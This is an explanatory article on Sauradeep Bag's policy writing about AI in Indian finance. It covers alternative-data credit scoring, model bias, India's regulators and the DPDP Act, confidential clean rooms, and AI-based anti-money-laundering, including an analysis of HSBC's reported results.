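# Sauradeep Bag on artificial intelligence in Indian finance and fintech regulation

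## Bag's writing and the institutions it concerns

Sauradeep Bag is an Associate Fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, and writes on digital currencies, emerging technology and fintech (financial services delivered mainly through software, and the firms that provide them). Bag is cautiously favourable towards artificial intelligence in finance. Bag argues that AI can bring credit to people with no credit history and help banks and regulators supervise the financial system and detect crime, but that institutions should adopt it with care, test it repeatedly and keep it under human judgement.

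Bag supports human oversight more firmly in some texts than in others. In *AI and credit scoring*, a commentary that ORF published in May 2024, Bag only asks whether lenders should add a human element to check accuracy and handle subjective cases. By August, Bag's tone was firmer. In *The Use of AI in Arresting Financial Crime* (2024), Bag calls human oversight "paramount", and in *AI and central banks* (2024), Bag warns against letting algorithms decide interest rates or the money supply. Bag does not explain the difference, but cost may be part of the reason. A central bank changes its interest rate a few times a year, while a lender that approves small loans in minutes has little room to pay for a human reviewer.

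### Background and publications

Bag works in ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. ORF Middle East's biography mentions experience in startups, impact investing (investment that seeks a social benefit as well as a return) and international development. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, says Bag has a master's degree in finance from the University of Edinburgh's business school. Australia's Lowy Institute lists Bag's main interests as digital currencies, emerging technologies and digital public infrastructure (the shared systems for identity, payments and data on which other services run). None of the three biographies mentions work inside a bank or a regulator.

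Digital currencies came first. ORF's list of Bag's articles from October 2023 to April 2025 has 23 entries, and the earliest seven all deal with cryptocurrencies or with digital money that central banks issue. AI first appears in a title on 30 January 2024, in an article about the armed forces. Eight of the 23 titles name AI, and only three of those eight point to finance:

- *AI and credit scoring: The algorithmic advantage and precaution* (31 May 2024)
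- *AI and central banks: Merging innovation with prudence* (16 August 2024)
- *Digital Personal Data Protection Act: Shaping India's AI-driven fintech sector* (23 December 2024)

Two more commentaries are also relevant, although their titles do not mention AI. *Can self-regulation navigate the fintech maze in India?* (2024) examines a plan for industry bodies that set and enforce standards for their own members, and *Beyond credit scores* (28 September 2024) returns to creditworthiness. Bag's longest text on the subject is the issue brief on financial crime, which ORF published in August 2024 and which has 19 pages and 31 endnotes. ORF scheduled Bag to present it at a seminar in Mumbai on 30 September 2024, before a panel that included the chief information security officer of the authority that regulates India's international financial centres.

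These works are policy commentary based on official statistics, press reports, academic papers and announcements by banks and technology firms. Bag ran no experiments and collected no data for them, so the reliability of the numbers depends on those sources. For example, the figures Bag reports on how well an AI tool performed at the bank HSBC come from Google Cloud and SymphonyAI, which sell such tools.

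Since May 2025, Bag appears to have returned mostly to digital currencies. ORF Middle East lists *United States' Crypto Vision* (August 2025) and *China's Evolving CBDC Architecture* (January 2026). A CBDC, or central bank digital currency, is a digital form of a country's official money. Bag's *Digital Currencies: From Idea to Implementation* appears in *Energy and Tech*, the July 2026 issue of the journal *ORF Global Quarterly*, edited by Stirling and Karacsony (2026). Bag's main texts on AI in finance date from 2024, before most of the Indian rules now relevant to the subject.

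One later work, *Brave New World*, discusses AI at some length. Anirban Sarma is the lead author, with Bag, Anulekha Nandi, Prateek Tripathi and Siddharth Yadav. It surveys AI, quantum computing, digital currencies and nanotechnology, and their prospects for 2026. It is the technology chapter of the first *ORF Global Quarterly*, which ORF Global (2026), a virtual centre dating from 2025, calls its signature publication. ORF Middle East put the chapter online on 12 February 2026.

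Its pages on AI cover rivalry between the United States and China, competing models of governance, military uses and energy demand. They mention finance only once, in a warning that fraud using deepfakes (convincing AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice) could become "mainstream cybercrime by 2026". They do not discuss lending models or AI in financial supervision. Its coverage of finance is mainly about digital currencies. Sarma and colleagues report that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, extended its trials of a retail digital rupee to large private banks and began pilots that represent bank deposits as digital tokens. They also caution that very strict tax rules and know-your-customer (KYC) requirements, under which financial firms must check their clients' identities, could push fintech talent and capital abroad.

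That caution is in slight tension with Bag's 2024 brief, in which Bag asks banks for stronger monitoring and verification against AI-assisted laundering. The two are compatible, since a check can be both stricter and better targeted, but the chapter does not reconcile them. It also does not attribute its parts to individual authors. Bag probably wrote much of the section on digital currencies, because it has almost the same title as Bag's July 2026 article. The passages on AI are safer to treat as the joint view of all five authors.

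### Who regulates what in India

India divides financial regulation by product, so a fintech firm with several products may answer to several authorities. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, describes the division as follows.

| Body | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of India (RBI) | Banks, non-bank lenders, digital payments and wallets |
| Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | Securities, investment and wealth platforms, online sale of mutual funds and bonds |
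| Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU-IND) | Compliance with anti-money laundering rules, including by firms that deal in virtual digital assets |
| Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India | Insurers' digital platforms, policy comparison sites, online brokers |
| Pension Fund Regulatory and Development Authority | The National Pension System and pension platforms |

The RBI matters most for Bag's subject because it regulates both lending and payments. An AI tool that decided who could borrow, for example, would raise questions for the RBI. It also licenses non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which lend without being banks, and sorts them into four layers by size, activity and risk, with stricter rules for the higher layers. SEBI protects investors, so an AI tool that recommended shares would raise questions for it.

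The Prevention of Money Laundering Act of 2002 requires banks and other intermediaries to keep records of specified transactions and report suspicious ones. According to Bag, the Financial Intelligence Unit receives these reports, and its analysts look for patterns across institutions and pass intelligence to regulators and enforcement agencies. A separate body, the Enforcement Directorate, investigates and prosecutes. If a bank's model flags a customer, the matter must therefore pass through several human institutions before it can become a criminal case.

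The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the Unified Payments Interface for instant transfers by phone, can look like a regulator to outsiders. Payment apps must meet its certification requirements even where the RBI does not license them directly. It has also set a limit of 30% on each app's share of the system's volume, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. The RBI keeps overall authority over the system under a 2007 payments law.

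A loan taken through a phone app can involve several of these institutions. The app's owner is often a lending service provider, a firm that finds customers and helps with credit scoring for a bank or an NBFC but does not lend its own money. The RBI regulates such a firm only indirectly, through the lender. Under the RBI's Digital Lending Directions of 2025, the loan must be in the regulated lender's name, and money must pass directly between the borrower's account and the lender's. The lender can get the applicant's bank statements through an account aggregator, a company with an RBI licence that passes on financial data when the customer consents. Those data may include mutual fund holdings and pension details, so SEBI and the pension regulator also support the arrangement.

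The RBI directly supervises the bank or NBFC that relies on a model to score borrowers, but it may not directly supervise the firm that owns the model. Self-regulation is one way to narrow that gap. Bag's August 2024 commentary is about the RBI's framework for self-regulatory organisations in fintech, which is meant to draw members from across the sector.

The rules have also changed since Bag wrote. In December 2024 the RBI announced an eight-member committee on AI in finance, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025). In August 2025 the committee proposed FREE-AI, a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) records two more changes, both from November 2025. The RBI consolidated more than 9,000 circulars and guidelines into 244 Master Directions, each specific to one category of firm, and repealed 5,673 obsolete circulars, the oldest from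 1944. The government also brought into effect the rules implementing the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (the DPDP Act). The Act applies to digital personal data in every sector, so lenders must comply with it as well as with their financial regulator's requirements.

### How a model learns from past cases

*Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), from the SEACEN Centre, a training centre for Asian central banks, describes AI as computing that performs tasks requiring human-like intelligence, such as learning from data, recognising patterns and making predictions. Most of the systems that Bag discusses rely on machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from past cases that a person supplies, instead of following a rule that a person wrote. Outlook Money's *How banks assess your credit risk without a credit score* explains that Indian lenders feed a model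 the repayment records of earlier borrowers, then use it to estimate the probability that a new applicant will repay.

One of the simplest models of this kind is logistic regression. It gives every fact about the applicant a weight, adds the weighted facts to a constant to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented example with two facts, the share of utility bills the applicant paid on time has a weight of 2, each bounced payment in the past year has a weight of −0.5, and the constant is −1. Someone who paid 90% of bills on time and had one bounced payment gets z = −1 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so p, the estimated chance of repayment, is about 57%. The lender decides what chance is high enough to lend.

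Training is the search for the weights. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the outcome of each old loan, measures the error and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the total. If p is the predicted probability of repayment, a common measure of error is −ln(p) for a borrower who repaid and −ln(1 − p) for one who defaulted. The estimate of 57% gives an error of 0.55 if the borrower repaid and 0.85 if the borrower defaulted. An estimate of 99% for a borrower who defaulted would give an error of 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more to the total. After many rounds the total stops falling. The lender then tests the model on loans kept out of training, because a model can fit old cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

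This procedure doesn't establish why people repay. The model captures patterns in the old loans, and its predictions hold only as long as those patterns do. A bad monsoon or a new type of customer can break them. This is the practical reason for the regular re-testing that Bag recommends, since a model that passed its tests two years ago may have become inaccurate even if its code hasn't changed.

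### Black boxes and bias

With two weights, anyone can see why the applicant in the example scored 57% and what would raise the figure. Many models are too complex to read this way. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of calculation, each of which mixes the results of the one before. Bag notes that such a network can have millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that correspond to the weights above. A bank could examine every parameter and still be unable to tell a customer which fact led to the refusal. People call such a model a black box. Bag sees this as a problem of accountability and fairness, because neither the rejected applicant nor the official who has to defend the decision can check the grounds for it.

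However, a lender has some choice over how opaque its model is. It can use a simpler model, though this may reduce accuracy. It can also change one input at a time in a complex model and see how the result changes, which roughly explains a single decision but not the model as a whole.

Algorithmic bias, or systematic unfairness to a group in a model's decisions, is a separate problem that even a readable model can have. Bag's account in *AI and central banks* starts with the training data. If past lending favoured wealthier applicants, or lenders refused whole neighbourhoods (redlining), a model that learns from those records will make similar decisions.

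This is most clearly true of a model trained to imitate loan officers' past approvals. A model trained on repayment, like the one above, does not copy the officers' decisions, but those decisions still limit what it can learn, because a lender knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. If its officers always turned away applicants from one district, the records contain almost no borrowers from there, and the model's estimates for that district are little better than guesses. If the lender then relies on those estimates to refuse the same applicants, it makes no new loans that could correct them.

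Bocconi University's *Who decides if you deserve loan* identifies data selection, labelling and training as points where human bias can enter. The missing district is an example of bias in selection. In labelling, somebody has to decide what counts as a bad loan, and if the label covers every payment more than a few days late, it will count against people with irregular incomes who pay late but in full. Training can add its own bias, because a model that minimises total error will tend to fit the largest group of borrowers best, even if it misjudges a small one.

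Leaving a sensitive fact such as sex out of a credit model does not guarantee fairness, because other facts can stand in for it. *Alternate credit scoring can further financial inclusion in India*, published in Outlook Business, suggests that a model that looks at the number of contacts in a phone may score women lower, since men enjoy greater social mobility. The article gives no measurements. To check a particular model for this effect, a lender would have to compare the model's scores and errors for men and women, which requires data on applicants' sex that the lender may have left out in order to be fair.

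## Credit scoring with alternative data

In a credit commentary for ORF, Bag writes that lenders in emerging markets have long relied on employment history and income, and that their strict criteria have shut out people who work informally or make little use of banks. Most people in India have no formal credit history, according to IFMR LEAD's *Alternative Scoring Models on Access To Credit Among the Financially Underserved* (2024).

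Cost was one obstacle to banks serving poor households in India. In *Financial Inclusion as a Path to Equality*, Alok and Ghosh (2026) cite estimates from before 2010, which predate India's digital identity system, that a bank spent $15 to $23 to sign up one customer because staff had to collect and check paper documents. A household that opened a savings account with 100 rupees, about $1.20, could never earn the bank that much. Alok and Ghosh also point out that lenders lack the information to judge easily whether a poor applicant will repay. Alternative data are meant to provide that information.

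### From bills and phone records to a loan decision

Bag's unranked list of substitutes for a credit history includes utility payments, online transactions, patterns of network use, mobile apps, browsing habits and social media activity. Some of these bear much more directly on a loan than others. Someone who pays the electricity bill every month is already meeting a regular obligation, which is close to what the lender wants to know, while browsing habits are useful only if they correlate with repayment.

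The lender's software first turns the raw records into numbers. It might reduce twelve electricity bills to the share paid on time, and a bank statement to the average month-end balance. The model then uses these numbers to estimate the probability of repayment, p, as in the earlier example of logistic regression.

What the lender does with p depends on the economics of the loan. Suppose it earns a share m of the loan when the borrower repays and loses a share d when the borrower defaults. It makes money on average if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × d, which means that

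p > d / (m + d)

With an invented margin of 10% and an invented loss of 60%, the cut-off is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%, so the applicant who scored 57% in the earlier example would get no loan. If the lender also spends 100 rupees, or 2% of the loan, on processing a 5,000-rupee loan, the cut-off rises to about 89%. Small borrowers therefore need higher scores than large ones unless the lender can process their applications very cheaply. A lender can also use the score to set the loan amount or interest rate, or to refer borderline cases to staff.

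### Evidence on financial inclusion

Bag argues that alternative data can improve financial inclusion. If a lender can estimate how likely people with no credit history are to repay, it can lend to those who probably will. Bag expects such loans to support businesses and education and to give people more lasting financial security, but says there is only "some" evidence that digital footprints can widen access.

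The best-known Indian test comes from Alok, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring*. They combined a large fintech lender's proprietary loan data with data from borrowers' phones: the number and types of apps installed, measures of social connections, and "deep social footprints" derived from call logs. They used machine learning to predict default and estimated that, if the lender had scored applicants this way, it could have lent to more people who had no credit score without increasing defaults. A summary of the paper, *Financial Inclusion and Alternative Credit Scoring*, adds that the phone variables predicted default better than credit bureau scores did.

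This supports Bag's central claim, but it is earlier evidence from one firm. The result on access comes from a simulation, and a lender that actually changed its rules might attract different applicants. The study also covers only people who owned a smartphone and had dealt with a fintech lender, so it can't show how the method would work for those with no digital trail. Since 2022 the RBI's digital lending rules have barred lenders' apps from accessing borrowers' contact lists and call logs, so a lender could not now copy the study's method in full.

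Newer work is more cautious about who benefits. *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), from IFC, the World Bank Group's institution for private-sector investment, describes AI and alternative data as redefining credit scoring for people without formal credit histories. IFC's accompanying summary, however, calls the benefits uneven and points to women and informal workers, who are among the people Bag most hopes to include. Both findings can be true, because a method can raise total lending while doing little for the borrowers with the fewest records.

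Indian policymakers are now looking at payment data. Ashok Lahiri of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, said in September 2026 that records from the Unified Payments Interface could improve credit appraisal and the pricing of risk for small firms (Business Standard, *India must leverage UPI data to bring MSMEs into formal credit*, 2026). A shop's daily receipts are better evidence of its ability to repay than its owner's call log, but the model will still have almost no payment data on a shop whose customers pay in cash.

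The inclusion argument also does not show that borrowers benefit from the loans. A repayment model predicts whether a borrower will repay, but the borrower may do so by spending less on food or taking a second loan elsewhere. Bag's commentary does not discuss over-borrowing. To show that people are better off, researchers would have to track their incomes and debts after the loan.

### Equal repayment, unequal approval

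Bag worries that lending models will learn discrimination from past decisions. Past lending in India would give them many examples. Dutta (2026) reports in *Intersecting Inequalities* that women and members of marginalised castes in rural areas still have limited access to timely and affordable formal credit. But a model can also treat two groups very differently even when both repay equally well and nobody involved is prejudiced.

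In an example with invented numbers, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would not. People in group A leave full digital records, while people in group B leave sparse ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, approved | 720 | 450 |
| Approval rate among good payers | 80% | 50% |
| Good payers refused | 180 | 450 |
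| Applicants approved who then default | 40 | 25 |
| Default rate among borrowers | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The difference comes from how much information the model has about each group. Suppose the cut-off is a little above 90%. Group A's records are detailed enough to separate most good payers from the rest, so the good payers' estimates rise well above the cut-off. The model has little information about group B, so many estimates stay close to the group's average of 90%, just below the cut-off. With a cut-off below 90%, the effect could reverse, and the lender might approve nearly everyone in group B, including most of those who would default.

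The last row shows why a lender might never notice the unfairness. Its borrowers from both groups default at the same rate, so its loan book looks fair. The unfairness is among the people it refused, and it doesn't know which of them would have repaid. One way to find out is to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. Some will default, which costs money, but the lender would learn whether it is turning away good customers.

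### Refusals without reasons

Alternative data make the unexplained refusals that worry Bag harder to fix. An applicant who is told that the problem is three missed loan payments can dispute the record or pay on time in future. If the reason is the mix of apps on a phone, even an accurate explanation leaves the applicant little to do except install different apps. If many applicants do that, the apps will stop predicting repayment.

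Bag tentatively suggests that blockchain might make the system more transparent, and adds that the technology has complexities of its own. A blockchain is a ledger that several parties hold copies of. Each new batch of entries contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous batch, so altering an old entry leaves visible evidence. A lender could use a blockchain to record which version of a model scored an applicant, when, and with what data. An auditor could then check that nobody had changed the record after a complaint.

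That would be useful in a dispute, but it would not explain a black-box model's decision. The ledger also would not show whether a utility company had reported a bill correctly. A permanent record is hard to reconcile with a person's right to have data corrected or erased, although a lender can keep the data elsewhere and put only the fingerprint on the ledger. Bag does not propose a particular design. For a single lender, an ordinary log with an independent auditor would probably provide most of the same benefits. The case for blockchain is stronger where several lenders share records and none trusts another to keep the master copy.

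### Das's warning about ageing models

The call for regular testing comes from Shaktikanta Das, who was RBI governor when Bag wrote. Bag reports that Das urged banks, non-bank lenders and fintech firms to be cautious about relying on pre-set algorithms to assess credit. Das wanted robust algorithms that firms would test regularly and re-evaluate periodically. The RBI was also encouraging firms to recalibrate their models as the economy, business sectors and types of customer changed. In Bag's account, Das's warning is about whether the models work. Bag agrees with Das about testing and adds questions about privacy and unexplained refusals.

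Recalibration can be simple. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 95% chance of repaying, but only 900 repay. If the model is a logistic regression, the lender can lower its constant by about 0.75, which reduces every estimate and turns 95% into 90%. The ranking of applicants does not change. If the ranking is wrong because a fact that once identified reliable borrowers no longer does, the lender has to retrain the model on newer loans.

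A lender needs some months to learn that a one-year loan has failed, and by then it may have approved thousands more on the same estimates. Bag makes a related point about models that track payment behaviour, which often signal a default only when the trouble is already becoming apparent. Lenders can watch for earlier signals, such as a change in the kind of people applying or in the share who miss a first instalment.

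Testing is also harder when another company built the model. In September 2026, RBI deputy governor Rohit Jain said that lenders remain responsible for managing risk even when a third party supplies the model or technology (Business Today, *Here's what RBI DG Rohit Jain said on need for more safeguards*, 2026). To meet this responsibility, a lender needs a contract that lets it test the supplier's model on its own borrowers.

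### Privacy and the DPDP Act

In the credit commentary, Bag asks why citizens should have to disclose private information to get a loan, and whether development should take priority over privacy. Bag does not quite answer, calling the issue a serious concern but saying it would be a mistake to lose sight of the benefits, above all financial inclusion. ORF filed Bag's earlier *AI and data* (March 2024) under privacy and data protection.

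The people who most need alternative scoring are also the least free to refuse it. A salaried applicant can offer a credit history instead, while a street vendor may have only phone data. If most reliable borrowers agree to share their data, a lender may also start to treat those who decline as risky. Some of the data belong to other people, such as the friends and relatives named in a call log, who never applied for a loan.

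The DPDP Act answers part of Bag's question. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) places duties on the "data fiduciary", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For a loan application, that is normally the lender. The lender must have the applicant's consent or rely on one of the Act's listed "legitimate uses". Before asking for consent, it must say which data it wants and why, and explain how to withdraw consent and how to complain. The applicant must be able to read this notice in English or any language listed in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. In a dispute, the lender must prove that it gave the notice and obtained consent.

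Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for a user's contact list. Even if the user agrees, the consent does not cover the list, because the app does not need it to provide its service. A lender might argue that browsing data are necessary for credit scoring because they make predictions more accurate, and an applicant could reply that lenders made loans for centuries without them. The Act does not define "necessary", so regulators and tribunals will probably have to settle this.

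Several other provisions affect a lender that uses AI:

- **Accuracy.** If the lender is likely to use personal data for a decision that affects someone, it must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. This helps an applicant whose paid bill appears as unpaid. It probably does not oblige the lender to look for more data on someone with a thin record.
- **Outside suppliers.** The lender remains responsible for what a data processor does on its behalf, whatever their contract says.
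- **Withdrawal.** Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. The lender must then stop processing the data within a reasonable time, unless the law requires or allows it to continue. Processing before the withdrawal remains lawful, so a lender probably doesn't have to retrain a model that has already learned from the data.
- **Breaches.** The lender must tell the Data Protection Board, the body that will enforce the Act, and every affected person. An explainer from PIB, the government's press office, says that the message to those affected must be in plain language and describe the possible impact.

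The Act has two limits that matter for Bag's concerns. It does not apply to data that people have themselves made public, and it gives the example of someone who blogs about personal views on social media. The Act would therefore let a lender score an applicant's public posts without consent, even though social media is one of the more intrusive sources on Bag's list. It also gives people no right to an explanation of an automated decision, although it does give them rights to information about their data, to correction and erasure, and to redress. The RBI committee's FREE-AI proposals address explanation more directly.

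The government can designate very large users of data, or users of sensitive data, as "significant data fiduciaries", which must conduct independent audits and impact assessments, according to PIB. Under *Rule 13* (2025), the government can also require them to keep certain data in India. An October 2026 order clarified the audit duties and the requirements for consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

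Most of these duties do not yet bind lenders because the government is bringing the Act into force in stages. MeitY, the information technology ministry, notified the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* on 13 November 2025.

| Date | Provisions of the Act that take effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board's structure, power to make rules |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent |
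| 13 May 2027 | Consent, notice, accuracy and security duties; individual rights; penalties |

*The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, 2026) gives the same May 2027 date for the main operational rules. Some lenders are preparing early. State Bank of India, the country's largest, has bought the software and hardware it needs and aims to comply by December 2026, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026).

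The ministry invited applications for the Data Protection Board's chairperson and four members in May 2026, but an official said that it had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Consent managers must register with the Board, so the registration provision took effect with nobody on the Board to carry it out. If the vacancies last until May 2027, borrowers will have new rights but no working body to hear their complaints.

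In the meantime, the RBI is relying partly on persuasion. In September 2026, Das's successor, Sanjay Malhotra, urged fintech firms to treat customer data as a fiduciary responsibility, which means handling it in the customer's interest, and warned them against exploiting regulatory gaps (Business Standard, *RBI Guv asks fintechs to treat customer data as fiduciary responsibility*, 2026).

### Confidential computing rooms

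In *AI and central banks*, Bag mentions a pilot of "confidential computing rooms", a technical approach to the privacy problem that lets firms train AI models on sensitive data without seeing it. The pilot is part of DEPA 2.0, the second stage of India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a framework for sharing data with consent. Bag says DEPA began in 2021 under the RBI's leadership and had grown to 415 entities, including banks and fintech firms. Its organisers were looking for lenders, technology providers and software vendors to test the confidential computing rooms.

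The rooms, which most engineers call confidential clean rooms, address banks' common reluctance to hand over their customers' files. A lender might build a better model from the records of five banks than from its own. *DEPA-Training*, by iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank that promotes the system, describes such data as fragmented and locked in silos.

The "room" is a protected part of a computer. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* explains that modern processors can isolate a program and its data so that even the company running the machine cannot observe or tamper with them. Before a bank sends any data, it needs to know that the room is genuine, so the hardware produces a signed report on the software it is running. This is called attestation. Microsoft, which sells such services, describes this check as a condition for access to sensitive data. The bank can then release its encrypted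 records only to that software.

In a confidential clean room, the lender's training code runs in a sealed compartment because the banks have no reason to trust it. *Confidential Clean Rooms for Compliant AI*, which Lokam (2022) presented for Microsoft Research India, describes a trusted program that intercepts everything that enters or leaves and checks it against rules agreed beforehand. The rules might let the finished model out but block any customer's record.

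Bag warns in the same commentary that AI systems may recall and expose data that people believed deleted or secure. Even after training is finished, a model that has memorised a customer's details can leak them. Engineers can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds calculated random noise during training so that no single person's record has much influence on the result. More noise gives stronger protection but usually a less accurate model, and the loss of accuracy tends to be greatest for small groups, about which the model has little information.

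The rooms don't replace consent or make a model fair. Pooling might help with thin records, since a person one bank always refused may have repaid a loan at another. A lender that does not record applicants' sex could also use a room to test its model for bias. If another institution holds that information, the room could match the two sets of records, compare the model's errors for men and women, and release only the totals.

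## Detecting money laundering and fraud

Banks also use models to look for crime in their customers' payments. The method resembles credit scoring, but money laundering is much rarer than unpaid loans, and a bank often never learns whether its suspicion was right. Bag's August 2024 issue brief covers this work, which is part of anti-money laundering (AML). AML consists of the laws, checks and reports meant to stop criminals from disguising the source of their money.

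### High costs and small seizures

Bag criticizes the present system for costing a great deal and recovering very little. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year, or 2% to 5% of world output. Bag cites research suggesting that the authorities seize between less than 0.1% and about 0.2% of this, or at most about $4 billion. Nobody can measure laundering directly, so the percentage is rough. But even if the true share were ten times higher, criminals would keep about 98% of the money.

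Bag's cost figures come from a 2023 survey of 1,181 decision-makers at financial institutions. The biggest increase was in salaries in Asia and the Pacific (75%) and in compliance technology in North America (78%). These are probably the shares of firms that reported an increase, not the size of the increase, but Bag's wording is unclear. Bag expects AI to save money on manual checks but says that buying and maintaining the tools adds to costs. The brief has no estimate of the net effect.

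Some of the causes that Bag describes have little to do with technology. Critics say that many governments care more about avoiding a bad rating from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international AML standards, than about stopping laundering. Better software would not change those priorities, and it might not increase seizures either, because investigators still have to act on what banks report. If they have no time for extra cases, a bank could report twice as many launderers and the authorities might recover no more money.

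### Rules and false alerts

Most banks began with rule-based monitoring, which applies if-then conditions that staff write in advance. In Bag's examples, the system raises an alert if a payment exceeds a set amount, or if a customer makes several payments within a short time. Rules can also use the average of a customer's payments and their standard deviation, which measures how much they usually vary. If a customer's transfers average 5,000 rupees with a standard deviation of 2,000, a rule that flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average would flag transfers over 11,000 rupees.

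That transfer might be a hospital bill or a wedding deposit. The rule can't distinguish these from crime, so a member of staff has to check. When the system wrongly flags a legitimate transaction as suspicious, Bag calls it a false positive. Lowering the limit catches more criminals but also flags more legitimate transfers, while raising it does the reverse. Rules also stay the same until somebody rewrites them, while criminals change their behaviour.

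Rules have the advantage that anyone can see why an alert went off, which may be one reason some banks keep them. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a guide from Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes a regional bank that still runs its old monitoring system. One machine-learning model ranks the alerts by priority, and another then scores the customer's behaviour as a whole.

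### What Bag expects from AI

Bag lists several uses for AI, which differ mainly in what the software examines.

- **Behavioural profiles.** The software learns what is normal for each customer and flags departures from it. A shop that pays in 100,000 rupees every evening would raise no alert, while the same deposit by a student might.
- **Risk scores.** A model combines facts such as past transactions, location and the other parties involved into one number, so that staff can start with the most worrying cases.
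- **Network analysis.** The software treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them. A group of accounts that looks harmless one by one may look odd when the lines all lead to the same place.
- **Text analysis.** Natural language processing, which lets software work with ordinary writing, can search messages and documents for signs of crime.

India's Financial Intelligence Unit already uses some of these methods. According to Bag, the second version of its information system, FINnet 2.0, scores entities and cases by risk so that analysts can act on the riskiest first. It also uses text-mining tools. Bag gives no figures on how well the system works. The unit depends heavily on the reports it receives, so if a bank's system misses a transaction, FINnet may have nothing to score.

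Training such models is harder than training a credit model. A bank usually learns that a payment was illicit only if somebody investigated it, so its records contain few examples of the methods that worked best for criminals. Bag describes a product from the software company Oracle that partly addresses this problem by running an artificial money launderer in a simulation. The bank knows which simulated payments are criminal, so it can count how many its controls miss. However, the test's value depends on how realistic the simulation is, and real criminals may behave differently.

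### The HSBC figures

Bag's main evidence that AI works is AML AI, a tool that HSBC developed with Google Cloud. Bag reports that it finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as the bank's previous system and raises 60% fewer false alerts. The numbers come from *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* (2023), an article on Google Cloud's blog by Richard May, an HSBC executive. Bag gives a range because the amount of financial crime that the bank identified doubled in commercial banking and rose almost fourfold in retail banking.

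HSBC compared the 12 months after it introduced the tool with the preceding 12 months of rule-based monitoring. It allowed for seasonal changes and left out the first month, when a backlog of cases might have distorted the result. The comparison is reasonable but has no control group, so a new wave of fraud or a change in how investigators classified cases could explain part of the difference. The result also depends on the judgment of HSBC's own investigators, who may have treated legitimate activity as suspicious or missed criminal activity.

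The sources also differ on what fell by 60%. Richard May writes that it was the number of alerts, while HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that it was the number of false positive cases, which is closer to Bag's version. The two are nearly the same when most alerts are false, so this discrepancy matters less than HSBC's and Google Cloud's interest in the result. Google Cloud (2023) used HSBC's detection figure to launch the product that June.

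Nobody outside the two companies appears to have published a test of the claim. The HKMA guide repeats both figures in a case study of an unnamed global bank whose story closely matches HSBC's, but it doesn't describe any test by the regulator. It adds that the bank filed more than 137,000 suspicious activity reports worldwide in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many of the reports were right.

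### Why most alerts would still be wrong

As a hypothetical example of what an improvement of this size would mean for the staff who review alerts, suppose a bank handles a million transactions, 1,000 of them illicit. The AI system finds twice as many of the illicit transactions as the rules did and raises 60% fewer false alerts.

| | Rules | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit transactions found | 400 | 800 |
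| Illicit transactions missed | 600 | 200 |
| False alerts | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Total alerts | 10,400 | 4,800 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 4% | about 17% |

The first column is realistic by the industry's own account. TechRadar's *Google Cloud wants to use AI to stop money laundering for good* reports that up to 95% of alerts in older systems are false. The second column is a large improvement because staff read fewer than half as many alerts and find twice as much crime, although five out of six alerts are still false.

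This happens because legitimate transactions outnumber illicit ones by 999 to 1. The AI system wrongly flags only 0.4% of legitimate transactions, but 0.4% of 999,000 is about 4,000. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than 800 legitimate transactions, or about one in 1,250. This supports Bag's call for human oversight, because a bank that froze every flagged payment without a review would mostly freeze innocent people's money.

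The system in the example already finds 400 of 1,000 illicit transactions, so it could not find four times as many. If HSBC's higher figure is right and detection in retail banking rose almost fourfold, the old rules there caught at most slightly more than a quarter of the crime.

### Unexplained scores and over-flagging

Bag applies the black-box objection to risk scores. A compliance officer who receives a high score needs to know what produced it before deciding whether to report the customer. In its guide, the HKMA similarly holds senior managers and boards responsible for AI systems that influence risk assessments, and expects them to be able to explain how the models work.

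Bag describes software from the Singapore firm Silent Eight that Standard Chartered, a British bank, uses to check customers' names against watchlists. The software recommends whether to treat a match as real and explains the recommendation in writing. But it was trained on analysts' past decisions, so if they were too quick to treat a common name as a match, it may repeat their mistake and give a plausible reason for it.

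Bag also warns that a model trained on biased records may flag people from certain regions or demographic groups too often. Suppose two districts have the same amount of laundering, but a bank's staff have always checked twice as many accounts in one of them. They will find about twice as many cases there, and a model trained on those cases will rate that district as twice as risky. The bank will then send staff back there, and they will find more cases. Random checks in both districts could break the cycle, as random approvals can in lending.

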